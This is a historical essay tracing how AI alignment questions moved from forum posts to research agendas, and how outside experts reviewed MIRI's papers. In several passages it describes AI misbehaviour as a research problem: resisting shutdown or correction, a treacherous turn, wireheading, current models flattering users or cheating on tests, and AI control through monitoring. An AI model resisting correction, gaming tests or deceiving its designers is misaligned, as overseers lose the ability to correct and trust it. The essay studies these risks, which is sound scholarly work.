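The argument about tools has a clearer result. Karnofsky was right that a very capable AI could start out as a program that mostly answers questions, and that nobody would need to write a single overall goal into it. The first widely used language models were like this. But companies now sell AI agents that write and run programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers often build them much as Tallinn described in 2011, with a simple program that repeatedly prompts the model for its next action and then carries it out. They had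 the motive the system administrator gave in 2012, since an assistant that has to ask permission for every step saves its user less work.

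## Which questions became standard, traced from posts to research agendas

The people who argued about takeoff and tool AI also had to decide which technical problems to work on. By 2016 a short list had become standard. Five questions on it are fairly easy to trace: how to specify human values, how to confine an AI or limit what it does, how to get it to accept correction, how it can trust a modified version of itself, and how it can learn from human approval.

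Three works did much to establish which questions became standard. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. On 23 December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014). In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One of them, Christiano, had been writing about alignment on his own blogs.

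### The five problems

Nobody can write down everything people care about, so a machine that pursues a written goal may do harm that the goal does not mention. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an AI designed to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps people to use as test subjects. An AI could understand what its designers meant and still not act on it, just as people know that sex is pleasurable because it led their ancestors to reproduce, but use contraceptives anyway.

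Instead of getting the goal right, people could try to keep the AI on an isolated computer, let it only answer questions, or design it to change the world as little as possible. But a clever search can find uses for equipment that nobody thought of. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a program meant to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

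Any first design will contain mistakes, so people need to be able to change it. But an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it is less likely to reach the goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one. Researchers want an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, and that has no reason to press the button or to keep people away from it.

An AI that writes a more intelligent version of itself cannot check everything the new version will do, because if it could, the new version would not be more intelligent. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. Löb's theorem, which also lets two FairBots cooperate, makes this difficult for an AI that relies on formal proofs. Such an AI can accept its successor's proof that an action is safe only if it can already prove that the action is safe, which defeats the purpose of building a successor.

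People who cannot write down what they want can still say whether they like a result, but they have little time to look. Amodei and colleagues suggest testing agents that see their real reward in only 10% of their attempts and have to find signs of it that are easier to observe. A cleaning robot whose real reward comes from a detailed inspection might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" usually agrees with the inspection, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer.

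### Ideas older than the forums

Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of ideas about AI risk stops in 1993, and it already contains three of the five questions. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots built to guard people from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomize anyone who resists. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1970 that switching off the power might not work, since a superintelligent machine would outwit whoever tried, so people should concentrate on its motives. Vinge made a similar argument about physical confinement in 1993. The timeline also includes some more specific ideas, such as what Bostrom later called a "treacherous turn": in a 1977 novel by Thomas J. Ryan, a computer worm fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

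One comment under Muehlhauser's posts quotes Versenyi's 1974 objection to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Versenyi argued that the rule cannot work unless the robot also has almost infinite knowledge of what is good or bad for people in any situation. Another comment quotes a 1949 book by Douglas Hartree, who described a calculation that went wrong because nobody had given the machine instructions for negative values of one variable. A human operator would have filled the gap without noticing it.

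Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas had developed gradually over many decades rather than appearing all at once in the minds of "a Few Great Men." When a reader doubted that the timeline had been worth the effort, Muehlhauser admitted that he had found no good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere. By then, people on the forums had either absorbed what the earlier writers knew or worked it out again themselves.

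The forums gave these questions a regular audience. In 1970 Good hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the dangers and the safeguards, and he proposed an association for the purpose. According to Muehlhauser, nobody founded one until the Extropy Institute in 1991 or the Singularity Institute in 2000. In the two or three decades before that, several able people stated the problem and moved on. The mailing lists brought together people who kept returning to it and who objected when somebody proposed Asimov's laws again.

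The forums have a better claim to having originated the question of how an AI can trust its successor. Good had described machines that design better machines, but the timeline lists no one before 1993 who asked how a machine could know that its successor would keep the same goals. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, devoted a chapter to the goals of AIs that rewrite themselves. Muehlhauser thought the essay addressed many problems that academics in machine ethics had mostly left untouched, including self-improvement and "wireheading", in which an AI tampers with its own reward signal.

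*Creating Friendly AI* also set some questions aside early. Yudkowsky called it "conservative" to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI, so a solution must not depend on confinement. He discussed a skeptic who imagines an AI that turns the solar system into computers to solve a mathematical problem. The example is frightening only because everyone in the audience can tell that people don't want this. Yudkowsky argued that if an AI fully understood whatever lets the audience tell, its designers might not have to compromise.

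### From utility indifference to corrigibility

Different people invented, named and published the question of correcting an AI. In *Utility indifference*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard ready to set off explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. This does not make the AI safe, because it could first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to the explosives, so that it would have no reason to do so.

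He did this by adjusting how much the AI values each outcome. Suppose the AI expects outcomes worth EU₀ on average if the detonator fails and EU₁ if it works. His method adds EU₀ − EU₁ to the value of every outcome in which the detonator works. This makes the two averages equal, so the AI gains nothing by sabotaging the detonator.

Armstrong also explained the method on LessWrong, where he credited Bostrom with finding a flaw in his first version. Applied to the detonator, Bostrom's counterexample has four equally likely worlds. The detonator fails in two of them, worth 2 and 0 to the AI, and works in the other two, both worth 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the method adds 1 to each world in which the detonator works:

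| | First world | Second world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detonator fails | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Detonator works | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

The AI is now indifferent, but only as long as it learns nothing more. If it learns that it is in the first column, it compares 2 with 1 and has a reason to sabotage the detonator.

In May 2014, Robert Miles gave the property Armstrong wanted its name when he suggested "corrigible reasoning" in a thread on Yudkowsky's Facebook page. Some later writers credited Miles with introducing the technical idea, and a commenter asked them to distinguish inventing a concept from naming it. In October, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced "Corrigibility", which Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong had written for a workshop at a large AI conference. They required, among other things, that an AI pass on its willingness to shut down to any subsystems it builds.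 No proposal they examined met all their requirements, and they described the problem as "wide-open". An AI that is still learning its values may also try to influence what it will learn, and Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adapted the 2010 idea of indifference to prevent this.

### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on reinforcement, 2006

Learning from approval came up on SL4 long before Christiano wrote about it. In June 2006 Yudkowsky was drafting a book chapter on the dangers of AI and wanted to use a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, as an example of failure. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested building an AI that recognizes happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and reinforcing whatever behavior produces that happiness. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the world with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

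Hibbard replied on 15 June, quoting and answering Yudkowsky almost line by line. He considered the example inconsistent because it assumed a machine clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. He added that reinforcement learning is a type of problem, not a particular program, so Yudkowsky could not refute it by pointing to one bad program.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI can tell two things apart without sorting them the way someone wants. In his example, an AI learns from three pictures of smiling people, labeled good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labeled bad. It then sees 18 new pictures, including two of smiling people and three of smiley faces. The rules "smiling people are good" and "anything with a smile is good" both fit all 15 training pictures, but they classify the smiley faces differently. He wrote that even a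 neural network "the size of a planet" could learn the wrong rule, because neither the new pictures nor more computing power would show which one the trainers had in mind.

Hibbard answered that people agree about what counts as a human being, so an AI will learn to agree too if its trainers reward it for agreeing. By 2004 he had replaced the fixed recognition of faces with two layers of learning. In the first, the AI learns what happiness is from whether people agree with its judgments. In the second, reinforcement favors behavior that leads to happiness as the AI understands it. Yudkowsky saw no important difference, since the AI might then build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

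Neither persuaded the other, but the exchange affected the chapter. Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to criticize the 2004 version instead. Yudkowsky refused because the later papers had no paragraph that would be as clear to an outsider, but he offered a footnote that mentioned the change and gave the address of Hibbard's reply, where Hibbard had already posted their emails. Although the example stayed, the exchange is a point in favor of the mailing list, because few authors get to dispute a book chapter's criticism of them before it is published.

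### The same question in today's models

Developers now train large language models in a way that resembles Hibbard's two layers. A model first learns to predict text. People then compare pairs of its answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers that the second network rates highly. Developers also reward models for solving problems whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests.

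Hibbard was right that reinforcement would play a part in training very capable systems, and that they would learn ordinary human categories. No leading model would mistake a smiley face for a person. Yet models trained on human approval often flatter their users, and models rewarded for passing tests sometimes cheat on them, even when they can explain what the user wanted. These models understand the category and still pursue something else, a combination Hibbard had called inconsistent. So far developers have usually been able to notice such faults and reduce them. The two men were really arguing about whether that will remain true of machines much more capable than people, and evidence from present models cannot settle the question.

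Yudkowsky and Hibbard both underestimated neural networks. Yudkowsky thought reinforcement learning was not adequate for intelligence. Hibbard thought it was, but insisted he had never proposed using ordinary artificial neural networks for it. Neither mentioned learning to predict text, which is how today's models get most of their knowledge.

Ten years later, Amodei and colleagues included both sides of the argument in one paper. They recommended training a model to predict human evaluations and using its predictions as the reward, which is close to Hibbard's proposal. They also warned that an agent may exploit errors in a reward learned by a neural network, and that a model can make mistakes with high confidence on inputs unlike its training data. These are Yudkowsky's objections in terms that a machine learning researcher could test. The paper cites Yudkowsky's chapter, and cites Hibbard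 for later work on wireheading, but does not mention that the two had disagreed.

### How posts became citable work

Christiano co-wrote the 2016 paper, so his ideas reached it directly. In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues say that their discussion of rare rewards "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of the authors. They also say that online writing by Christiano and by Jacob Steinhardt, another author, inspired parts of the paper. They cite Armstrong's 2012 LessWrong post "The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed" for the idea of an agent that has little effect on its surroundings. The reference gives only the post's title and year, so few readers would have known that the idea came from a forum.

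MIRI more often turned posts into reports and then cited the reports. Only two of the 56 references in Soares and Fallenstein are blog posts, while 14 are MIRI reports, notes or drafts. They credit updateless decision theory to Dai but cite a MIRI report by Daniel Hintze instead of Dai's post. MIRI's collection *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists a supporting paper for each of the agenda's six topics, all dated 2015 and written or co-written by Soares. A reader could learn the questions from these papers without visiting LessWrong.

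Kaj Sotala, who had summarized the takeoff debate for MIRI, surveyed proposed solutions with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), published in the journal *Physica Scripta*. The survey sorts the proposals into actions society could take, external constraints on an AI's behavior, and internal designs that make an AI safe. It gave academics a journal article to cite for ideas that had been scattered over years of discussion. But neither the 2014 agenda nor the 2016 paper cites it, so it was probably not the main way the questions reached machine learning researchers.

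Bostrom's book probably mattered more. Before it came out, Muehlhauser described it as an attempt to organize a decade of published and unpublished work by the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, with new insights added. Soares and Fallenstein cite seven of its chapters by number, often for points that people had first argued about online.

Personal contact helped as well. Amodei and colleagues thank Karnofsky, Beckstead, Dewey and Herreshoff for discussions, and all four had taken part in earlier debates or research on the subject. Ideas traveled through drafts and conversations before appearing in the paper, roughly as the academics who answered Vance would have predicted.

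For each stage, the table below gives the earliest date these records support. Earlier posts may exist, especially on confinement, which the mailing lists discussed long before 2012. The last column lists the chapters of *Superintelligence* that Soares and Fallenstein cite on each subject.

| Question | Before the forums | Online | Report or paper | Chapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying human values | 1947, Williamson's novelette | 2001, Yudkowsky's long essay | 2008, Yudkowsky's book chapter | 12, 13 |
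| Confining or limiting an AI | 1970, Good | By 2001 | 2012, article by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom | 9 |
| Accepting correction | 1970, Good | 2014, the word "corrigible" | 2010, report on indifference; 2014, "Corrigibility" | 8 |
| Trusting a successor | None found | 2001, Yudkowsky's long essay | 2013, draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff | 4 |
| Learning from approval | None found | 2006, SL4; 2015, Christiano's blog | 2004, Hibbard | None |

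For the first four questions, seven to twelve years passed between the first online text and a paper or draft, except that the report on indifference came before the name. People discussed ideas quickly on forums but often took a long time to write up the results.

### The agendas of 2014 and 2016

The two agendas appeared only eighteen months apart, but they have surprisingly little in common.

| Question | 2014 agenda | 2016 paper |
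|---|---|---|
| Specifying human values | One of six main topics | Two of five problems, on side effects and on gaming the reward |
| Confining or limiting an AI | A clause on containment and an open problem on low impact | Containment in a list of defenses; low impact under side effects |
| Accepting correction | One of six main topics | A brief mention |
| Trusting a successor | One of six main topics | Absent |
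| Learning from approval | Absent | The main approach to one of five problems, limited human oversight |

The other three topics in the 2014 agenda were decision theory, logical uncertainty and how an agent can model a world that contains it. The other two problems in the 2016 paper were how an agent can explore without causing a disaster, and how a model should behave when given data unlike its training data. Amodei and colleagues treat both as subjects with a large academic literature. The forums and blogs therefore contributed to at most three of the paper's five problems, and the researchers also drew on academic work for those three, including studies of advertising systems that reinforce their own choices.

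Both agendas mention the evolved radio. Soares and Fallenstein use it to argue that testing a system is not enough, because the program would not have found its solution on a simulated board that had only the features its designers thought relevant. They conclude that researchers need a theory of what the system is supposed to do. Amodei and colleagues list the radio among cases where a program follows its instructions only literally. They then propose experiments in which researchers could observe agents doing the same thing.

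The difference is clearest in how they treat low impact. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to tell an AI not to affect the physical world when its own memory is physical, and leave the question there. Amodei and colleagues try several definitions:

- An agent could pay a penalty for any difference between the world now and the world at the start. It would then also resist changes that other people make.
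- The comparison could be with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But for a robot carrying a heavy box, suddenly doing nothing may be the worst option.
- The penalty could depend on how many different results the agent is able to bring about. A button that cuts off the power to a million houses would then count as one bit, since there are only two choices.

None of these works, but a researcher can program each one and see how it fails. The proposed first test is a simulated room where an agent has to move a block without breaking any vases, even though it hasn't been told to avoid them.

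MIRI partly followed this change. Taylor et al. (2016) set out eight further research areas for advanced machine learning systems and noted that many of them already interested the wider machine learning community. They kept two aims from the 2014 agenda: specifying the right values and limiting the damage if those values are wrong.

### What the forums neglected

The 2014 agenda never mentions neural networks. By then they had transformed image recognition, and the 2016 paper would soon cite their success at video games and Go. The omission was probably not due to ignorance, because Hibbard and others had repeatedly brought up machine learning. In *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the LessWrong thread about the document, one commenter doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the machines existed. The commenter wrote from experience that having even a primitive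 prototype was "immensely valuable" in thinking about safety.

Academic work on machine ethics received little more attention. Muehlhauser named more than 30 earlier works in AI, philosophy and psychology that *Creating Friendly AI* could have cited. In January 2006 Yudkowsky still believed there were "no existing major works to cite" on his topic. The 2014 agenda cites Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's 1994 call for safe software agents, but none of the standard books on machine ethics.

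The most important question to be dropped was probably whose values an AI should have. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge in a footnote that the answer could be its operators, all humans or all thinking creatures, and that control by a few people would be a serious moral hazard. They then leave the philosophy aside, which made the technical problem easier to state. Researchers on the fairness and accountability of AI later put the question at the center of their work, and the two groups still rarely work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one side. The forums cannot be the only cause of this divide, since many of these authors never used them.

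### Founders' tastes or reasoned priorities

MIRI may have chosen decision theory and logic because its founders enjoyed them, and the dates give this some support. Yudkowsky and his collaborators were already studying self-reference and decision theory between 2005 and 2007, at least seven years before Soares and Fallenstein published reasons to study them. Four of the agenda's six topics continue that kind of work.

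Soares and Fallenstein had anticipated the complaint that their agenda looked like general AI theory. They wanted problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that mattered more for safe AI than for AI in general. They also wanted problems that nobody could safely leave to an early AI. For example, an AI with a reason to deceive its designers should not be the one to work out how to prevent deception.

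They argued for starting with theory by pointing to the history of chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player, which would search through every possible sequence of moves. No program can do this, but programmers can use the ideal to understand what their shortcuts are supposed to approximate. Without such an ideal for intelligence in general, they thought, people might build a very capable system that works "for reasons we don't quite understand". That is a fair description of today's language models, which companies built without such a theory.

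These reasons excluded some attractive topics. The agenda leaves out program verification, the use of logic to prove that software does what it should, because many researchers were already studying it. A group of logicians choosing by taste alone would surely have kept it. Technical research also had a practical advantage. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, someone from MIRI other than Yudkowsky explained that academics responded much better to it than to work on strategy.

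But the stated criteria do not explain why MIRI ignored neural networks, since hardly anyone was studying whether neural networks would pursue the right goals, and the 2016 paper soon listed plenty of experiments that researchers could start at once. A better explanation is Yudkowsky's 2006 forecast to Hibbard that reinforcement learning "is not the true Way". Someone who expects another method to produce advanced AI has little reason to study the safety of this one. He may not have spoken for everyone at MIRI eight years later, but the agenda's preference for idealized reasoners fits the same expectation. Later developments have undermined that preference more than any other part of the program.

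### The five questions in 2025 and 2026

Learning from approval has had by far the most practical influence, since companies use it to train the models they sell. Its central difficulty is still that people cannot check everything, as the 2016 paper described, and this becomes more serious as models produce work that few people can judge. The question of values is now largely part of the same research. Developers write documents about how a model should behave and train it to follow them, so they again have to worry about cases the documents do not cover.

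Confinement has returned under the name "AI control". Researchers restrict what an AI agent can access and monitor what it does, because its goals may be wrong. Roytburg and Miller list AI control, alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) among the main kinds of work that grew out of the 2016 agenda. Yudkowsky was reluctant to rely on confinement in 2001 because he had a superintelligence in mind, but it is a reasonable precaution for systems that are not yet far more capable than people.

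How to build an agent that accepts correction is still an open problem. In a workshop paper, Nayebi (2026) began from the five requirements in the 2014 paper "Corrigibility", the first of which is that the agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button. Researchers can now also test whether real models resist correction, which they could not do in 2014.

The question of trusting a successor has changed the most. AI systems now help build their successors, but neither they nor the companies prove theorems about those successors. The companies rely on tests and human judgment, which give a weaker guarantee than Soares and Fallenstein had hoped for.

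## What outside experts found when they reviewed the work

If volunteer readers checked work as well as referees do, experts who reviewed it later should have found little to correct. Two such reviews are public. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked twelve people to review recent work by MIRI. In his 2018 blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published most of his referee's report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares.

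Critics who say that this research lacks rigor may mean that the results are wrong, that the writing is too unclear for anyone to check them, or that the results have little to do with making AI safe. Referees can catch errors and editors can fix unclear writing, but neither can make an irrelevant result useful.

### Five results and twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI, which its director, Karnofsky, had criticized on LessWrong four years earlier. The foundation found MIRI's research especially hard to judge because it often fell outside any academic subfield, so few people had the right background. It asked for the most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months and reviewed five:

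- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on how software could check proofs about its own later versions.
- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy.
- "Inductive Coherence", by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, on giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, on predicting the results of calculations that take longer and longer to finish.
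- An unpublished result on "logical induction", which MIRI presented in person and asked the foundation to keep confidential.

The selection favored newer staff at the request of the foundation, which wanted to know what additional employees would contribute. The selection left out the paper Soares had expected outsiders to like best, which was about the "grain of truth" problem in game theory.

The foundation sent the four written papers to its technical advisers Christiano, Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, with two advisers assigned to each paper. They knew the subject well, but all four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which takes a different approach from MIRI's. The foundation also sent the papers to seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who ran the foundation's program on AI risk, spent about 100 hours studying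 MIRI's agenda.

The outside reviewers had to say what was new in a paper, whether its argument was sound, whether it drew on the right earlier work, and how clear it was. They also estimated how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. The advisers mainly judged whether the obstacle the paper addressed was real, how far the paper went toward removing it, and how promising the work was compared with other research on safe AI.

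### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did best in the reviews. It is about how a program can trust its successor, which is difficult because a program that relies on proofs cannot prove that its own logical system is fully reliable. In their solution, each version of the program assumes slightly more than the next one. A program that must keep working through *n* updates starts by assuming that *n* extremely large sets exist, one inside another, and each successor assumes one fewer.

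The outside reviewer found the paper "exceptionally well-written" and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and that Fallenstein and Kumar did not seem to have built the proof checker such a program would need.

"Inductive Coherence" impressed neither of its outside reviewers. One noted that its algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. If that means 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, the algorithm takes about 4 billion steps for *n* = 5 and about 18 billion billion for *n* = 6. The same reviewer suspected there was no way to tell how close an early estimate was to the final one. The other reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not. An adviser thought the paper was better written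 than most conference submissions but saw little connection to safety. A system could meet the paper's standard and still assign complete certainty to something it had not proved, as long as it eventually corrected itself.

An outside reviewer found several gaps in the proof of the main theorem in the paper on delays. For example, Garrabrant and his colleagues applied an inequality that holds for any fixed number to a number that depended on chance. The reviewer thought the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. The reviewer also listed nine works on learning from delayed results, some of which the paper had missed, and pointed out that the paper wrongly described one earlier theorem as requiring bounded delays.

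The second outside reviewer of that paper, a specialist whom the foundation had chosen, knew of no earlier work on unbounded delays. The forums' readers were therefore not unusual in overlooking precedents.

| Paper | Errors | Writing | Work needed to match it | Advisers' view of its promise for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection | None reported | Excellent | Under a year, for about 20 qualified people | "Fairly typical" and "Less promising than usual" |
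| Inductive Coherence | None reported | Mostly clear | No estimate | Between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual" |
| Unbounded Delays | Gaps in the main proof | Reviewers disagreed | From a day or two to a month or two | "Less promising than usual" or "No special claim to relevance" |

The estimates for the paper on delays differ so much partly because the reviewers were measuring different things. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The reviewer who had found the gaps thought an expert would need a couple of weeks for the ideas and a month or two for a correct proof.

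In a review, one adviser traced MIRI's interest in logical uncertainty back to Wei Dai, but added that "perhaps someone else should get the credit". The adviser linked to one of Dai's LessWrong posts, so at least one of the experts was reading the forum as well as the papers.

### The verdict and the first grant

Overall, the reviewers considered the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the main exception, and opinions of Kosoy's draft were very mixed. The advisers compared everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They stressed "unsupervised" because they thought a supervised student would achieve substantially more in that time. A supervisor would probably have known the literature on delayed feedback, whereas a researcher on a forum learns of it only if someone who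 knows it happens to read the post and replies.

The advisers were even less convinced that the research mattered. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if people used deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to build transformative AI within 20 years. (Transformative AI would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.) Ten of those years have passed, and the most capable systems all come from deep learning. Their developers do not use theories like MIRI's to make them safe, so this part of the review has held up well.

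Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. It instead gave $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, and explained why it still made a grant. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about it longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The foundation wanted some people to study how standard approaches could fail. It also wanted to recognize MIRI's early writing on how to give an AI the right values, which went back to 2001, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

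The foundation also believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem or afraid to be associated with it. A review of proofs would not reveal this drawback of working outside academia.

### MIRI's reply

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) answered the criticisms one by one and accepted many of them. He called the harsher review of the paper on delays "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it. He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", though by MIRI's account the theorem was true and only the written proof was incomplete. Taylor then wrote up the missing steps, and the team added them to the online version.

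Soares rejected other criticisms. A reviewer had asked why the paper did not use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper contains an example designed to make this method fail. In the example, one coin flip settles a whole run of predictions, nobody sees the result until the run ends, and each run is much longer than the last. When a long run comes up heads, a forecaster who always says "heads" has a better record than one who correctly says 50%, so the method gives more weight to the wrong forecaster.

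Soares also thought the reviewers had missed how two of the papers fit together. "Inductive Coherence" shows how to respect logic, so that the probabilities of statements that cannot both be true never add up to more than 1. The paper on delays shows how to respect statistics, so that each possible value of a distant digit of π gets the same probability. The simple ways of doing each did not work together, and trying to combine them led to logical induction. He was also not looking for practical algorithms, and he counted even a hopelessly slow one as progress because no computer could carry out the existing ideal methods.

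He thought the real disagreement was over how hard it would be to make a very capable AI safe without understanding how it reasons, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The reviewers could not have settled either point by checking proofs.

Before the reviews came in, Soares predicted how the outside reviewers would rate each paper. The last column roughly summarizes what they wrote.

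| Paper | "Good" | "Meh" | "Bad" | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection | 10% | 65% | 25% | Good |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Meh |
| Unbounded Delays | 8% | 57% | 35% | Bad |

Treating the three forecasts as independent, Soares gave this outcome a probability of 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.35, or 2.1%. Someone who thought each rating equally likely would have given it 3.7%. Three papers are too few to judge a forecaster by. Soares was right that most reviewers would be unimpressed, but he misjudged which paper they would admire, and he had written that he would be quite surprised if they found serious technical flaws.

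Yudkowsky had already given a reason to discount the verdict. In an email that Soares included with his comments, he argued that techniques people could use in a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He wrote that progress meant stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were unsolved. He cited Armstrong's proposal to make an AI indifferent to being shut down, which had failed but taught people something.

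This is partly true, since corrigibility did become a standard research problem. But if reviewers would likely be unimpressed whether or not MIRI was succeeding, outsiders cannot use reviews to tell a deep, simple idea from a trivial one. They have to wait and see whether other people find the idea useful.

### Logical induction and the second grant

The confidential fifth result came closest to passing that test. MIRI released the full paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), soon after the first grant. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), begins with a defect in ordinary probability theory. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so probability theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit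 is not a 7, the reasoner must give the claim that it is a probability of zero. Anyone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%, but the theory doesn't allow that.

Their solution treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market:

1. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%.
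2. Traders buy and sell at these prices every day, while a separate program slowly proves more and more statements.
3. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader who uses a reasonably fast method and limits possible losses can make unlimited profits.

This one requirement makes prices respect both logic and statistics. Suppose the market charges 60 cents for "the digit is a 7" and 50 cents for "the digit is not a 7". A trader can sell one share of each for $1.10 and later pay out exactly $1. Or suppose the market charges 15 cents for the claim that a digit is a 7, for every digit far along in π. A trader who sells shares in 1,000 of these claims collects $150 and pays out about $100. Since traders could repeat either trick forever, a logical inductor must eventually stop offering such prices.

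Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the requirement. They list twelve properties that a good reasoner should have, many of which earlier philosophers and logicians had asked for. They designed their method to have only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow. However, the guarantees cover only the long run, not how good the prices are on a particular day. Reviewers had disliked the same limitation in "Inductive Coherence".

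Specialists still admired the result. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which builds on it, calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty.

In 2017 Dewey estimated that MIRI's research on idealized reasoners, if it matured, had about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI. He started from roughly 20%, because he thought early advanced AI would probably not fit MIRI's formal descriptions and because few AI researchers supported the work. He then halved this figure because another approach, based largely on Christiano's ideas, might make MIRI's unnecessary. In that approach, people train an AI to reason in ways they approve of. Dewey had also looked for cases where a complete mathematical description of an AI system had helped someone fix or avoid a problem in a real one, and had found none.

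He published this assessment online and invited replies. One commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticized it. A commenter also noted that the four advisers all had a background in machine learning or favored that approach. The comment named regular contributors to the Agent Foundations Forum who could have reviewed the work instead. These contributors would have understood the papers more quickly, but several later joined MIRI, so they would have been poor judges of whether the research mattered to anyone else.

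Open Philanthropy nevertheless renewed its support sooner than expected, with $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the first grant. One main reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several other grants in the same field, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement. The other was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

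The foundation's other advisers still left it skeptical, so it was in effect following Dai's rule that a good idea needs only one specialist to recognize it. That rule can make sense for a funder who hopes for a few very large successes, but one specialist's approval is weak evidence about the quality of MIRI's work as a whole.

### Functional decision theory

Dewey was more positive about MIRI's decision theory. After talking to a very small number of philosophers who had studied it, he felt fairly sure that it was a significant advance. He blamed its lack of support among other philosophers on social dynamics and poor communication. The philosopher Schwarz gives his own explanation for this lack of support in his report.

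The paper he refereed, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), presents a successor to the timeless and updateless theories of 2009. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that more than one person or machine may compute. Under this theory, an agent should ask which output would lead to the best result. For example, if you and an exact psychological twin each choose whether to cooperate, you should assume that your twin will choose as you do. You each get $1,000,000 if you both cooperate and $1,000 if you both defect, so you should cooperate.

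Their list of people who had explored similar ideas includes Dai and Christopher Meacham, whom the 2014 papers on cooperating programs had not cited.

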